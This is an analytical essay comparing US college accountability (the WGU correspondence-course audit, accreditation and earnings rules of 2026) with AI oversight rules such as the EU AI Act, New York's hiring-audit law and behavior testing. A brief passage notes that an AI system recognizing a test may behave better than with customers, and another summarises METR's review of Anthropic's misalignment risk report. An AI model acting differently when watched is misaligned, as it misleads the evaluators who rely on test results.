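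The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Western Governors University Was Not Eligible to Participate in the Title IV Programs* (2017) covered the year from July 2013 to June 2014. The auditors chose the three largest programs, in business, teaching and nursing, which required 102 of WGU's 980 courses. They read each course's outline, suggested weekly pace and any calendar of live events, and counted the planned contacts with an instructor about the subject. They included contact with course mentors and evaluators' feedback on assignments, but excluded calls from student mentors because WGU's job descriptions and the mentors themselves indicated that student mentors did not teach. They also excluded computer-marked tests, and recorded videos that did not lead to contact with an instructor.

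They concluded that 69 of the 102 courses were correspondence courses.

| Planned contacts with an instructor | Courses | Students added to the count | Share of all 61,180 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 32,927 | 53.8% |
| One | 27 | 3,431 | 5.6% |
| Two | 10 | 1,541 | 2.5% |
| Total | 69 | 37,899 | 62% |

Under the Department's handbook, a student who took even one of these courses counted as a correspondence student. That put WGU over the 50 percent limit on correspondence students, so the auditors recommended that it repay the $712,670,616 in federal aid that it received in the following two years, plus any aid it had received since then.

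WGU objected that the auditors had reviewed only a tenth of its courses. This objection was weak because finding more correspondence courses could only have raised the share of students taking them. The 32 courses with no planned contact alone put WGU over the limit, so WGU would have failed even if the auditors had accepted a single contact as "regular". The case depended on who counted as an instructor and whether course documents were enough to show how WGU taught.

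WGU argued that its accreditor had recognized student mentors as faculty, so their regular calls counted as interaction with an instructor. The Office of Inspector General replied that the law required an instructor, and that the accreditor itself had described student mentors as advisers. WGU also argued that students interacted with faculty whenever they used an interactive curriculum that faculty had designed. The auditors answered that this would make the distinction between distance education and correspondence meaningless. They were right, because faculty can also design lessons that are sent by mail.

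WGU had a better argument about the evidence. It said course mentors used data to find struggling students and contacted them, though the course outlines did not mention this. The auditors said WGU had supplied no evidence that this happened regularly. One course mentor had estimated that about half of students did not need individual help, because they used videos, live events and other resources.

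In January 2019 the Department's student aid office refused to recover the money. It had examined WGU's records of contact between students and academic staff, along with the accreditor's favorable findings, according to the U.S. Department of Education. In its letter, the office cited "the ambiguity of the law and regulations and the lack of clear guidance" during the audited year and said WGU had made a reasonable, good-faith effort to comply, Higher Ed Dive reported. The 2014 guidance on competency-based education came out after that year ended. Department officials said the Inspector General agreed with the decision, according to the Associated Press (2019).

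The 2020 regulation made a similar finding harder to reach. A student now counts as a correspondence student only if at least half of the courses they take in a year are correspondence courses. Auditors would need to look at each student's full list of courses to repeat the WGU calculation. If a college appeals a finding that it misclassified a course, the Department will now rely on the accreditor's or state agency's requirements to judge the appeal.

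### Did the audit find bad teaching or an unfamiliar design?

Education Next's *Government Accountability Goes Unaccountable* called the audit's conclusion ludicrous because the auditors had read course descriptions without observing how students learned. It compared this to judging a Yale lecture class by its syllabus. The criticism is mostly fair. The auditors said they had not assessed whether WGU's model improved educational quality. They also could not confirm that they had the right course outlines, because WGU did not track which version applied to which term, so they had to rely on a senior official's written assurance.

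The auditors could have gathered better evidence. To check whether students had started their courses, they read mentors' notes and assessment records for a sample of 25 student terms, but they did not use a similar sample to find out how often students had heard from someone who knew the subject.

Another finding shows how poorly some of the rules fitted WGU's design. A week of instructional time counted only if it included at least one day of scheduled instruction or an examination. The auditors applied this rule to nine full-time students and found that their courses gave eight of them between 8 and 40 weeks, although WGU defined its academic year as 52. That is a serious shortfall if weeks measure teaching, but the count is less informative about a university that lets students move on as soon as they can pass.

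The missing contact with instructors may still have harmed some students. WGU had planned no instructor contact in 32 courses, so a student who was stuck might have had to ask for help. Weekly calls from an adviser are of limited use to a student failing statistics if the adviser cannot explain the subject. Commenters on the 2020 rule cited research suggesting that underprepared students tend to do worse in online programs and that contact with teachers matters to quality.

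Still, WGU looked very different from the schools that had inspired the rule. Advance Schools, the Chicago correspondence company, had far more salespeople than instructors, and schools like it could profit when students dropped out. WGU charged between $2,890 and $4,250 for each six-month term, however many courses a student took, and required its mentors to keep in touch with students. The audit's method would probably have failed both schools. It identified a possible weakness in WGU's unfamiliar design, but the auditors would have needed records of actual contact with students, and ideally evidence of what students had learned, to establish how much that weakness mattered.

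### Human involvement in AI rules

The EU's AI Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Under Article 14, the maker must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its results, guard against relying on it too readily, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 requires the employer using the software to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

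These provisions are fairly strong on who oversees the system and what they must be able to do, but they set no general rule on how often a person must look at its decisions. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where in most cases two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In hiring, though, an employer could give a trained recruiter full authority to reverse rejections and then send that recruiter 400 an hour. A regulator could object that this oversight was not effective, but would then have to argue about what "effectively" means, much as the WGU auditors had to argue about "substantive".

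New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers similar hiring software. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers must have an independent auditor compare how the software treats applicants of different races and sexes. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the software.

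But the law applies only when the software "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that happens only when an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer that gives half the weight to the score and half to a recruiter's rating can therefore conclude that the law does not apply, even if the recruiter gives nearly everybody the same rating and the score in effect decides who gets the job.

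The employer makes this judgment itself and does not have to file it with anyone. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website therefore cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law or has decided that it is exempt. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty. The EU's AI Act also lets the makers of some listed systems decide that their system is not high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. But the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires them to document that decision and register the system, and it denies the exemption to systems that profile individuals.

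| | College interaction test | EU human-oversight rules | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What human involvement does | Keeps a course out of the correspondence category | Fulfills a duty on high-risk systems | Can take a tool outside the law |
| Who qualifies | Instructors who meet the accreditor's standards | People with competence, training and authority | Anybody |
| How often they must be involved | On a schedule suited to the course | No general rule | No rule; the weight of the score matters |
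| Who first decides the category | The college, subject to its accreditor | The maker, with a record | The employer, without a filing |

New York's approach gives employers the strongest reason to add a token human, because doing so may exempt them from the audit. The college test creates a similar incentive, but it at least specifies who the human must be and what they must do.

Weak enforcement made this worse. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, found the city's enforcement "ineffective", with problems including poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection also did little proactive enforcement and reviewed bias audits inadequately, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State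 Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Better handling of complaints will probably have a limited effect. Applicants rarely know how an employer weighed a score, and those who apply to companies that consider themselves exempt may never learn that they were scored. More proactive inspections could find employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt, but could not stop others from arranging their hiring to qualify for the exemption.

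### Testing a definition before adopting it

Before adopting a definition, drafters can check it for these problems by imagining two organizations. One is a nominal complier, which does the least the words allow. The other is an honest innovator, which prevents the harm in a way the drafters did not expect. Suppose a city wants to require that "a person must review every rejection" made by hiring software.

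1. Write down the harm. Here, the software rejects qualified people and nobody notices.
2. Design the cheapest nominal complier. A recruiter clicks through 400 rejections an hour, spending nine seconds on each.
3. Design an honest innovator. An employer lets the software reject nurses who have no valid license, after checking the state's register, and has trained recruiters spend several minutes on every other rejection.
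4. Judge both using only the evidence that an inspector will have. If that is a written policy, the clicking recruiter passes and the more careful employer fails.
5. Change the wording or the evidence, then try again. The city could exempt rejections based on a verified legal requirement. For the rest, inspectors could slip 40 qualified applicants into the pile of rejections and count how many the reviewers rescue. A low rate of reversals in ordinary work would not settle the matter, since it could mean that the software was accurate or that nobody was reading.
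6. Require a record from anybody who claims to be exempt. An employer could file a one-page explanation of how it uses the score, and inspectors could check a random sample against its hiring records.

Sometimes no wording will separate the two. The city could then give the innovator a temporary waiver and supervise it as a trial, while keeping the stricter rule for everyone else. WGU operated under such waivers until 2005, when the Department approved it to continue in the ordinary aid system. But when the auditors arrived, the Department still had not settled how the ordinary rules applied to WGU's division of teaching work.

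## Measuring results as well as resources and procedures

The auditors who examined Western Governors University counted planned contacts between students and instructors but did not measure what the students had learned. An assessor can check what an organization has, what it does, or what happens to the people who rely on it, and these checks can lead to very different conclusions about the same college or AI system.

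| Kind of standard | College example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | The college employs enough qualified people to teach nursing | The company employs enough trained staff to review an AI system's decisions |
| Procedures | The college reviews its nursing program regularly and corrects weaknesses | The company assesses the risks of each new version before release |
| Results | At least a set share of nursing graduates pass the licensing exam | The system gives dangerous advice in no more than a set share of test cases |

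Results matter most to students and patients, but an assessor can't rely on them alone. A new college has no graduates, so its accreditor can only look at its resources and procedures. An assessor also can't tell from a low pass rate on a licensing exam whether the college taught badly, admitted unprepared students or lost its best instructor.

Standards for resources and procedures depend on the assumption that certain inputs lead to good results. That assumption is weakest when the method of teaching is new. In 1999, an accreditor might have known from decades of experience roughly what a good campus library does for students, but it had no such experience with online mentors.

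### How much accreditors ask about results

In 1992, Congress told accreditors to look at results. DFI (2026), a conservative policy group, recounts that the law required standards on "success with respect to student achievement" in relation to a college's mission. It named course completion, licensing exams and job placement as possible measures. According to Penn Hill Group, the regulations allowed accreditors to apply different standards to different colleges, let each college establish its own, and consider the named measures only "as appropriate".

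Most large accreditors used that leeway. Ithaka S+R classified every standard in 14 handbooks that the seven formerly regional accreditors issued between 2013 and 2025. Few standards set a specific threshold for student performance or attached a consequence to missing one, and few covered loan repayment or graduates' jobs in detail. The accreditor for the South told colleges to "use multiple measures to document student success" without specifying how to apply them. By contrast, NECHE, the New England accreditor, required colleges to publish measures that included graduation, licensing, employment and loan repayment or default, but let each college define its own.

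Some national accreditors were stricter. The Accrediting Commission of Career Schools and Colleges sets thresholds for completion, job placement and licensing pass rates in each program. Vocational accreditors can do this more easily because a welding course, unlike a history degree, prepares students for a specific job.

An accreditor can also press a college during a self-study or a visit about results that its handbook leaves out. But Ithaka S+R reports that accreditors usually sanction colleges over money rather than academic performance, so the visits probably don't make up for much of what the handbooks omit. It adds that little rigorous research connects any particular accreditation practice to how students do, so it is uncertain how much students would gain if every accreditor copied the vocational thresholds.

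### Comparing online students with campus students

Simply comparing the completion rates of online and on-campus students can be a badly misleading way to judge an online degree, because the two modes attract different people.

Suppose that 65 percent of a college's full-time students finish, compared with 35 percent of students who hold full-time jobs, and that these rates are the same online and on campus. If the campus has 800 full-time students and 200 with jobs, 59 percent of its students will finish. If the online program has 100 full-time students and 900 with jobs, only 38 percent will. The online program looks far worse, even though studying online didn't change either group's completion rate.

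An accreditor can partly correct for differences between online and classroom students by comparing those with similar jobs and earlier grades, but not for things the college never recorded, such as determination or a sick parent at home. If more students want classroom places than the college can offer, a lottery would do better, because chance would decide who studied online.

Averages can also hide poor results among underprepared students, who tend to struggle online, as commenters on the 2020 rule warned. A program could serve 40-year-old working nurses well, fail 18-year-olds who struggle with algebra, and still have a respectable average.

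A program's value also depends on what its students would have done otherwise. For somebody who works nights three hours from the nearest campus, the alternative to an online degree may be no degree. A program that teaches somewhat worse than a classroom could still leave that student better off. But a student who borrows for a year and then drops out may be worse off than if the program had never existed, so a college that claims to widen access should have to show how the students who gained access fared.

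Accreditors could have gathered much of this evidence when they first approved online degrees. Where a college taught the same course online and in person, its accreditor could have required a common final exam, graded by someone who didn't know which students had studied online. It could also have required one definition of withdrawal for both groups and asked how students did in the next course, since a lenient instructor in the first course can't inflate those grades. The first results would have been available within a year or two. Even the federal trial of distance education produced no reliable comparison of this kind.

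### Delay and manipulation

Many important results arrive too late to guide an approval. If a four-year online degree opens in 2027 and officials measure earnings two years after graduation, the first figures will be for 2033. By then the college may have replaced the instructors, the software and most of the courses. Earlier signs, such as whether students return for a second term, are less important in themselves but more useful to an accreditor because it still has time to act on them.

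Colleges can also improve a figure without improving anything for students. Job-placement rates are especially easy to inflate because the college often decides who counts. If 100 students start a course and 50 graduate, the college might exclude ten graduates as unavailable for work and find that 32 of the other 40 have jobs. It could then advertise a placement rate of 80 percent, although only 32 percent of the students who started the course graduated and have jobs, and some of those jobs may be unrelated to the course. In the 1970s, the Veterans Administration let correspondence schools exclude graduates in this way.

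A college could also inflate its job placement rate through its definition of a job. It could count a single day of work, or hire its own graduates for a few weeks around the survey date. An accreditor can make this harder by fixing the list of students on the day they enroll, requiring a reason for each exclusion, and phoning a sample of employers six months later.

A college has less control over loan defaults, since it does not keep the records, but it can influence when they happen. Cohort default rates exclude any default after the second fiscal year, so a college could call struggling borrowers and help them postpone payments until then. Some would benefit from the delay. For others, interest would keep accruing, and a default a month after the cutoff would never appear in the college's rate. An accreditor could catch this by also asking how many borrowers owed less than when they started.

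### A federal test of graduates' earnings

A separate federal rule, finished in July 2026, puts more weight on graduates' earnings than accreditors ever did. The Department of Education's *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (2026) carries out a law that President Trump signed a year earlier. According to NAICU's *Final Program-Level Accountability Regulations Released* (2026), a program loses access to federal Direct Loans if its graduates' earnings fall short of a benchmark in two years out of three. A college with too many students in such programs can lose all federal student aid. Accreditors have no part in deciding which programs pass. The main provisions take effect in July 2027.

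The arguments over this rule show how much depends on apparently minor definitions. The law ties the benchmark to the median earnings of people aged 25 to 34. ACE, the main association of American colleges, objects in *Higher Education Groups Urge Changes to Proposed Federal Accountability Framework* that people under 24 now outnumber older students among those completing undergraduate certificates. A 23-year-old who has just finished a certificate could fall below the benchmark simply because they have less work experience. ACE and its allies proposed a comparison with high school graduates aged 20 to 24, which seems fairer for those students but would also be easier to pass.

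Another dispute was over which graduates to include in the calculation. Litke (2026) proposed treating annual earnings below $10,000 as zero, to exclude graduates who deliberately earn very little while they prepare to fully enter the workforce. Excluding someone who lives on a small stipend may be reasonable, but the rule would also exclude people who could find only a few hours of work a week.

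The effect could be large. Suppose nine graduates earn $5,000, $7,000, $9,000, $22,000, $26,000, $30,000, $34,000, $38,000 and $42,000. Their median is $26,000. Without the three lowest earners, it is $32,000, so a program facing a benchmark of $30,000 would pass instead of failing, even though no graduate earned more.

The source of the data matters too. TICAS (2026), a group that campaigns for affordable college, urged the Department to use tax records and to bar appeals based on alternative earnings figures. Tax records miss cash that graduates don't report, which could penalize programs in some trades. But with tax records, a college can't skew the results by surveying only the graduates it expects to be doing well.

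### The outcome requirements in the 2026 accreditation rule

The accreditation rule that the Department issued in October 2026 leaves the judgment about results with accreditors but gives them a longer list to consider. The August draft, which the Department adopted without substantive changes, calls for a review of student achievement at the level of both the college and the program, "including minimum expectations". According to the U.S. Department of Education, the review covers:

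- results in state licensing or certification exams, where a program leads to one;
- retention, completion or graduation, including whether grades reflect what students learned;
- employment and further study after graduation;
- scores on relevant standardized tests for admission to a higher degree, where available;
- educational and economic returns compared with the total cost of attendance.

Accreditors can measure economic returns with the federal earnings data, state wage records from unemployment insurance, or another reliable source. The rule does not set the minimum for any measure.

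It is less clear how many of the measures an accreditor has to use. Rounds (2026), in *Negotiators Reach Consensus on Accreditation Reform*, written for the think tank Third Way, describes minimum standards on all of them as mandatory. Blake (2026), in *Higher Ed Groups Push Back on Trump's New Accreditation Rule*, reports that accreditors would need to use at least one of the Department's categories and datasets. The rule's text supports both readings to some extent. It joins the measures with "and", but it first requires accreditors to review achievement "as appropriate" to their own standards. If one measure is enough, an accreditor could rely on graduation rates and ignore earnings, and a college could raise its graduation rate by making its courses easier.

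The Department wanted objective measures alongside subjective ones. Blake (2026), in *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight*, quotes Nicholas Kent, the Department's chief higher education official, who accused accreditors of acting as "a cartel" and said the rule would hold colleges to "meaningful outcomes". Several accreditors, student groups and university lobbyists told the Department that they too wanted more attention to student outcomes, though many doubted that accreditation was the right way to get it. Rounds notes that the sharpest controversy in the negotiations was over the rule's provisions on intellectual diversity, academic freedom and civil rights.

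The legal objection to the outcome measures is serious. Rounds points out that the Higher Education Act bars the Education Secretary from prescribing the standards that accreditors use to assess student achievement. The Department can answer that it has listed subjects and left accreditors to set the pass marks. But an accreditor told to set a minimum for graduates' earnings can't reject earnings as a poor measure of a divinity degree, unless the words "as appropriate" allow it to. A broader reading of those words makes the rule easier to defend in court but reduces what it requires.

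Some negotiators also objected to admission tests for higher degrees. Students may take such a test years after they graduate, and colleges don't teach it for credit. Rounds gives the LSAT, the law school admission test, as an example. Admission tests look like the weakest measure on the list, because only graduates who want to go to law school take the LSAT, and a college worried about its average score could discourage the weaker ones from taking it.

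The Higher Learning Commission (HLC), one of the largest accreditors, was more concerned about the work involved. In *Last Chance to Comment*, it warned that requirements for accreditors become requirements for colleges, which may need extensive policies and systems they do not yet have. A large university could probably add another report to the dozens it already files, but this would be harder for a college with 300 students and one person handling data. The small college's programs might also have so few graduates that one person's new job would move the employment rate by ten percentage points.

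Different accreditors will also set different minimums, and the same rule makes it easier for a college to change accreditors. Colleges with poor outcomes might therefore move to more lenient ones. The U.S. Department of Education can block a move meant to evade oversight, but it would have to identify the motive. In its August proposal, the Department acknowledged that it had considered this risk in 2019, when it last loosened the rules, and said that few colleges had changed accreditors since then. That is somewhat reassuring, but the new minimums will give a weak college a stronger reason to move.

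One provision replaces a procedural standard with a test of results. An accreditor may not unreasonably restrict a certificate or degree that takes less time than usual if its graduates do about as well academically, professionally and in employment as those of longer programs. This test makes sense for a program with a record, and it would have suited Western Governors University better than counting weeks of instruction. But a new short program has no graduates to compare. An accreditor could give it provisional approval, limit its enrollment and set a due date for its first results.

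### Management certificates and tests of AI behavior

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is mainly evidence about a company's procedures. Those procedures are useful because a company without them will probably discover its mistakes late. But a company's error rate can remain high even if it reviews the rate every month and assigns somebody to reduce it.

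A behavior test measures the error rate directly. Testers decide what counts as a failure, give the system a set of tasks and count the failures. These tests have the same weaknesses as college outcome measures. Testers may choose easier tasks than real users bring. Some harms take months to appear, and the developer may have changed the system by then. A developer that knows the questions can train the system to answer them, just as a college can drill students for an exam. An AI system that recognizes a test may also behave better than it does with customers.

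An assessor also has to ask why a result is good. METR, the evaluation group, did this in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

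METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It also saw examples, missing from the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So METR could agree with the conclusion and still reject much of the case for it. Similarly, if a college's graduates all found work because a new factory had opened nearby, its placement rate would be accurate but a poor measure of its teaching, and might fall sharply when the factory closed. Anthropic's low risk depends on its models' limited capabilities, which are at least as temporary because each new model is likely to be more capable. A certificate that recorded only "low risk" would omit the most important part of METR's finding, which is that the judgment depends on those limits.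 The certificate would need to state this and require a new review before the company releases a substantially stronger model.

### A pharmacy assistant that passes on procedure and fails on results

An imaginary pharmacy chain uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about medicines. If a customer describes a dangerous combination of drugs, the assistant is supposed to refer them to a pharmacist. The chain has a senior manager responsible for the system, a written risk assessment and a training course for staff. Each month, two pharmacists read 50 conversations and every complaint. A certifier inspects the records, finds that the staff have followed all these procedures, and approves the management system.

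A second assessor tests the assistant itself. Before starting, the assessor and the chain agree that the assistant must refer at least 98 percent of dangerous cases in each language the chain offers. The assessor writes 400 new questions and doesn't show them to the chain.

| Language | Dangerous cases | Referred to a pharmacist | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300 | 297 | 99% |
| Spanish | 100 | 81 | 81% |
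| Both | 400 | 378 | 94.5% |

The assistant fails because it misses almost one dangerous case in five in Spanish. The assessor then checks the procedures to find out why nobody noticed. Both pharmacists read only English, so their 50 conversations were all in English. Complaints had not helped either, because a customer who receives a confident wrong answer has no reason to complain until somebody falls ill, and perhaps not even then. The staff could not have found this fault by following the procedure, though they had done everything it required.

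The chain should stop the assistant from answering medicine questions in Spanish and send those customers to a pharmacist. The assessor should also test more English cases. Three misses in 300 is an observed rate of 1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be almost 3 percent, which is above the agreed limit of 2 percent. Ten misses in 1,000 cases would be the same observed rate, but would give much better reason to believe that the true rate was below the limit.

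After the chain corrects the Spanish version and adds a reviewer who reads Spanish, the assessor should test that version again with different questions. Reusing the first 100 would mostly show whether the developers had fixed those 100 answers.

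## Approving the assessors

The pharmacy chain was lucky that its second assessor wrote new questions and tried them in Spanish. A weaker assessor might have written 400 easy questions in English and passed the assistant. Customers could not have told the two assessors apart, so somebody has to check assessors before the public relies on them. The Education Department checks college accreditors through recognition, and the rule it finished in October 2026 makes recognition much easier for new accreditors to get.

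### How an accreditor gains recognition

The existing procedure, which applies until July 2027, has four steps, according to the U.S. Department of Education:

1. The accreditor applies. A newcomer also sends letters of support from colleges it has accredited and from educators, plus a letter from at least one college that intends to rely on it for access to federal aid.
2. Department staff review the application. They invite public comments, read the accreditor's files and any complaints, and make site visits. If a newcomer fails the basic eligibility requirements, they return its application. Otherwise they write a draft analysis, allow at least 180 days for a reply, and then rate the accreditor's compliance with each criterion as full, substantial or lacking.
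3. The National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity considers the case and makes a recommendation. The Education Secretary and the two houses of Congress appoint its 18 members.
4. A senior Department official decides. The official can grant or renew recognition, with or without follow-up reports, or can deny, limit, suspend or end it. The accreditor can appeal to the Secretary.

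Staff read documents and watch some of the accreditor's campus visits and decision meetings, according to a U.S. Department of Education summary of the process.

The official does not have to follow the committee's advice. Moody (2026) reports in *ED Restricts Membership for Cosmetology Accreditor* that the committee wanted to end recognition of the National Accrediting Commission of Career Arts and Sciences. In October 2026 the Department instead barred the commission from adding members and warned it of harsher action if it did not fix a range of problems. This middle course stops a weak accreditor from growing while preserving aid for students at the schools it already covers.

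In September the committee deadlocked, for at least the second time, over the accreditor of law schools. *ED Accreditation Committee Recommends Suspending APA* (Moody, 2026) reports that at the same meeting the committee recommended suspending recognition of the American Psychological Association's accreditor over alleged failures to address antisemitism. That allegation concerns civil rights more than the accreditor's ability to judge psychology programs. Whoever oversees AI auditors will have similar power to press them on matters other than their competence.

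Recognition lasts at most five years. Under the new rule, accreditors whose colleges receive a substantial share of federal aid must file a full application each time they seek renewal. Most others can show that they meet selected criteria and attest that they still meet the rest, but must file a full application at least every third cycle. Full reviews of a small accreditor could therefore be 15 years apart. The Department can demand a full application sooner, for example after serious complaints or a rapid increase in the number of colleges the accreditor covers.

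### What recognition covers

Each recognition has a scope, which lists the kinds of colleges, programs and degrees that the accreditor may assess for federal purposes. An accreditor that wants to add doctoral programs must apply and show that its policies cover them. If it has never made a decision about such programs, the Department can limit how many it accredits at first and ask for a report on those decisions.

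Adding a new delivery mode is easier. When Congress lifted the limits on online teaching in 2006, it required an online program's accreditor to have distance education within its scope. But under the Higher Education Act, a recognized accreditor only has to notify the Department in writing to add distance education. Its standards must address the quality of online teaching, but it does not need a separate set for online programs.

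As a safeguard, Congress required the advisory committee to review an accreditor that has expanded its scope in this way if enrollment at one of its colleges that teaches at a distance grows by 50 percent or more in a fiscal year. The committee must review the change of scope at its next meeting. Because the threshold applies to each year separately, a college could grow by 49 percent every year and be more than seven times as large after five years without triggering a review.

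A scope that includes distance education is therefore weak evidence that an accreditor knows how to judge it, as the Inspector General's audits of two large accreditors showed. An AI overseer would make the same mistake if it approved an auditor to test chatbots and then let the auditor send a letter to add systems that can spend money or change files without human approval.

### The two-year rule

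New accreditors face a circular problem. The Higher Education Act requires an accreditor to show "the ability and the experience" to do its work before the Department of Education recognizes it. But a college gains little by hiring an unrecognized accreditor, because the approval does not give the college's students access to federal aid. Without colleges to assess, the accreditor cannot gain the experience it needs.

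The Department's regulations made this harder by requiring accreditors to do at least two years of accrediting work before seeking recognition. The review typically took another two to three years, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Regulatory Guidance Relating to the Criteria and Process for Initial Recognition* (2026). During those four or five years, any college that supported the newcomer also had to keep its existing accreditor or lose federal aid, so it had to meet two sets of standards at once.

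The Department of Education counts only four new accreditors since 1999 whose accreditation can help qualify a school for federal student aid. They specialize in midwifery, massage therapy, vocational schools that do not grant degrees, and Jewish studies, so none could have been an alternative for an ordinary university. The most recent gained recognition in 2015.

New accreditors probably faced obstacles besides the two-year rule. In 2019 the Department stopped tying the largest accreditors to regions, which in principle let a newcomer accredit any college in the country, yet it had recognized no new accreditor of this kind by September 2025. Established accreditors also have names that employers and other colleges know, which regulation can't give a newcomer.

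The Department first loosened the two-year rule by reinterpreting it. In February 2026 it announced that the two years could begin once an accreditor had incorporated, adopted bylaws and taken one further step, such as adopting a set of standards. The accreditor had to complete the two years before the Department's decision, but could apply sooner. This was a generous reading of a regulation that required two years of work "prior to seeking recognition". The October rule drops the requirement.

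| | Two-year rule as written | February 2026 interpretation | Rule from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time in operation | Two years before applying | Two years before the decision | None |
| What starts the clock | Accrediting work, including decisions on colleges or programs | Incorporation, bylaws and one step such as adopting standards | Not applicable |
| Accreditations granted before recognition | At least one | At least one | At least one |
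| Length of the Department's review | Typically two to three years | 6 to 12 months intended, after an eligibility check of up to 60 days | About 240 days, by the Department's estimate |

To apply under the new rule, an accreditor must legally exist, have standards and operating procedures that meet federal requirements, and have a process for accepting applications. At least one college or program must have applied to it, and it must have accredited at least one before the Department grants recognition. If no college or program relies on it for access to a federal program two years later, its recognition ends.

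The last condition measures demand for the accreditor, which is weak evidence of its quality. The condition before it gives a newcomer with a single applicant a strong motive to approve, because the newcomer cannot win recognition if it turns that applicant down, however good its reasons. The old rule had the same flaw, but an accreditor was likely to see more than one college over the two years the rule required.

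The two years could show the Department whether a new accreditor held meetings and kept records, but not whether its judgments were right. Even a college approved on the accreditor's first day would not have graduated a four-year class by the time the accreditor applied for recognition.

The new rule reduces scrutiny of newcomers, when watching them more closely would have been a better substitute. The Department says the existing rules call for three site visits by its staff. It has reduced this to one, which may consist of reviewing files at the accreditor's office, so staff could recommend a newcomer without ever having seen it examine a college.

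The Department is right that the Act does not mention two years, but it does require experience, and a court might doubt that one favorable decision is enough.

### New accreditors arrive

The best-known newcomer is the Commission for Public Higher Education, which Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, announced in 2025 while attacking the existing accreditors as a "cartel". Its first decision, in October 2026, was to accredit Florida Polytechnic University (Inside Higher Ed, *Aspiring Accreditor Approves First Institution*, 2026). At least ten institutions in Florida, Georgia, North Carolina and Texas have sent it letters of intent. Public university systems in several states say they will switch to it (Henderson, *College Accreditation Rule Finalized*, 2026).

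The commission does not yet have federal recognition, so Florida Polytechnic and the others will keep their existing accreditor, the Commission on Colleges and Universities, at least until the new one is recognized. This avoids the entry problem, but the universities have to pay for two accreditors. Large public universities can afford that for a few years, especially when their state's leaders want them to do it. A new accreditor without such backers would find it much harder to persuade a small private college to do the same.

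Another new accreditor, the National Association for Academic Excellence, gained five independent colleges as founding members in October, according to *5 Colleges Sign On as Founding Members of New Accreditor* (Knott, 2026). The federal government has awarded nearly $15 million to support new accreditors and colleges that want to gain or change accreditation, according to the U.S. Department of Education.

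Both newcomers set up before the October rule was final, which suggests that organizations with determined sponsors could overcome the old barriers, high as they were. The new rule will matter more to organizations without such sponsors.

### Does competition raise or lower standards?

Supporters of easier entry point out that only seven accreditors control access to federal aid for more than 3,000 colleges. Beltramini (2026), writing for the American Council of Trustees and Alumni, a campaign group, calls the system a "closed loop" in *Department of Education Releases New Accreditation Regulations*. The Department expects that, given a real choice, colleges will look for accreditors that suit their missions, and accreditors will improve to keep them. An accreditor that asked for less paperwork or understood online teaching better could then win members from its rivals.

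Part of this argument has support from an established accreditor. Maria Toyoda heads the WASC Senior College and University Commission, one of the seven. In Inside Higher Ed's *The Education Department's Push for Accreditation Reform Could Backfire* (2026), Toyoda agrees that more institutional accreditors would bring healthy competition, but is less comfortable with competition among programmatic accreditors, which could "water down" what they require. The distinction makes sense. If nursing accreditors compete for members by requiring less clinical training, patients bear the risk but have no say in which accreditor a nursing school picks.

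Opponents see a general danger in the Education Department's accreditation rule. Ha (2026), in *Accreditation Needs Reform. ED's Forthcoming Proposed Rule Misses the Mark*, published by the advocacy group EdTrust, argues that the rule would weaken accountability. Dozens of higher education groups warned that it could lower the bar for new accreditors, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Trump's Accreditation Overhaul Finalized* (2026). They worry that colleges choose the accreditor while students and taxpayers rely on its judgment. A college might prefer an accreditor because it is more perceptive or because it is easier to satisfy, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

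One established accreditor has already changed its standards with a rival in mind, if *Race to the Bottom Continues with Revised SACSCOC Accreditation Standards* (Rainwater, 2026) is right. The post, on the blog of the American Association of University Professors' magazine, describes draft standards that the Commission on Colleges and Universities issued in June 2026. The draft left out academic freedom and the faculty's share in governing colleges. The president of Florida Polytechnic, which later became the new accreditor's first member, cochaired the committee that wrote the draft.

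The episode suggests a race to the bottom but does not clearly show one. The commission restored standards on both subjects in September, after professors objected. Rainwater also thinks some later additions, such as a standard on intellectual diversity, anticipate the new federal rule. It is hard to separate what the commission did to keep its members from what it did to please the government. A college could also drop a standard on faculty governance without teaching its students any worse, though many professors would dispute that.

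*Will Trump's Accreditation Revamp Force Campus Changes?* (Blake, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent of the college presidents who answered an American Council on Education survey said the changes would not make their college more likely to switch accreditors. About as many said the changes would not promote academic innovation or reduce what they spend on accreditation. These answers weaken both the fear that competition will lower standards and the hope that it will raise them, since an accreditor has little reason to improve if its members never leave. But the presidents were describing their intentions, and a college about to lose its accreditation may be more willing to switch.

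In August the Department acknowledged that data on the likely effects were scarce and asked the public for research on how accreditation reform affects competition and quality. It then answered more than 7,000 comments in just over a month.

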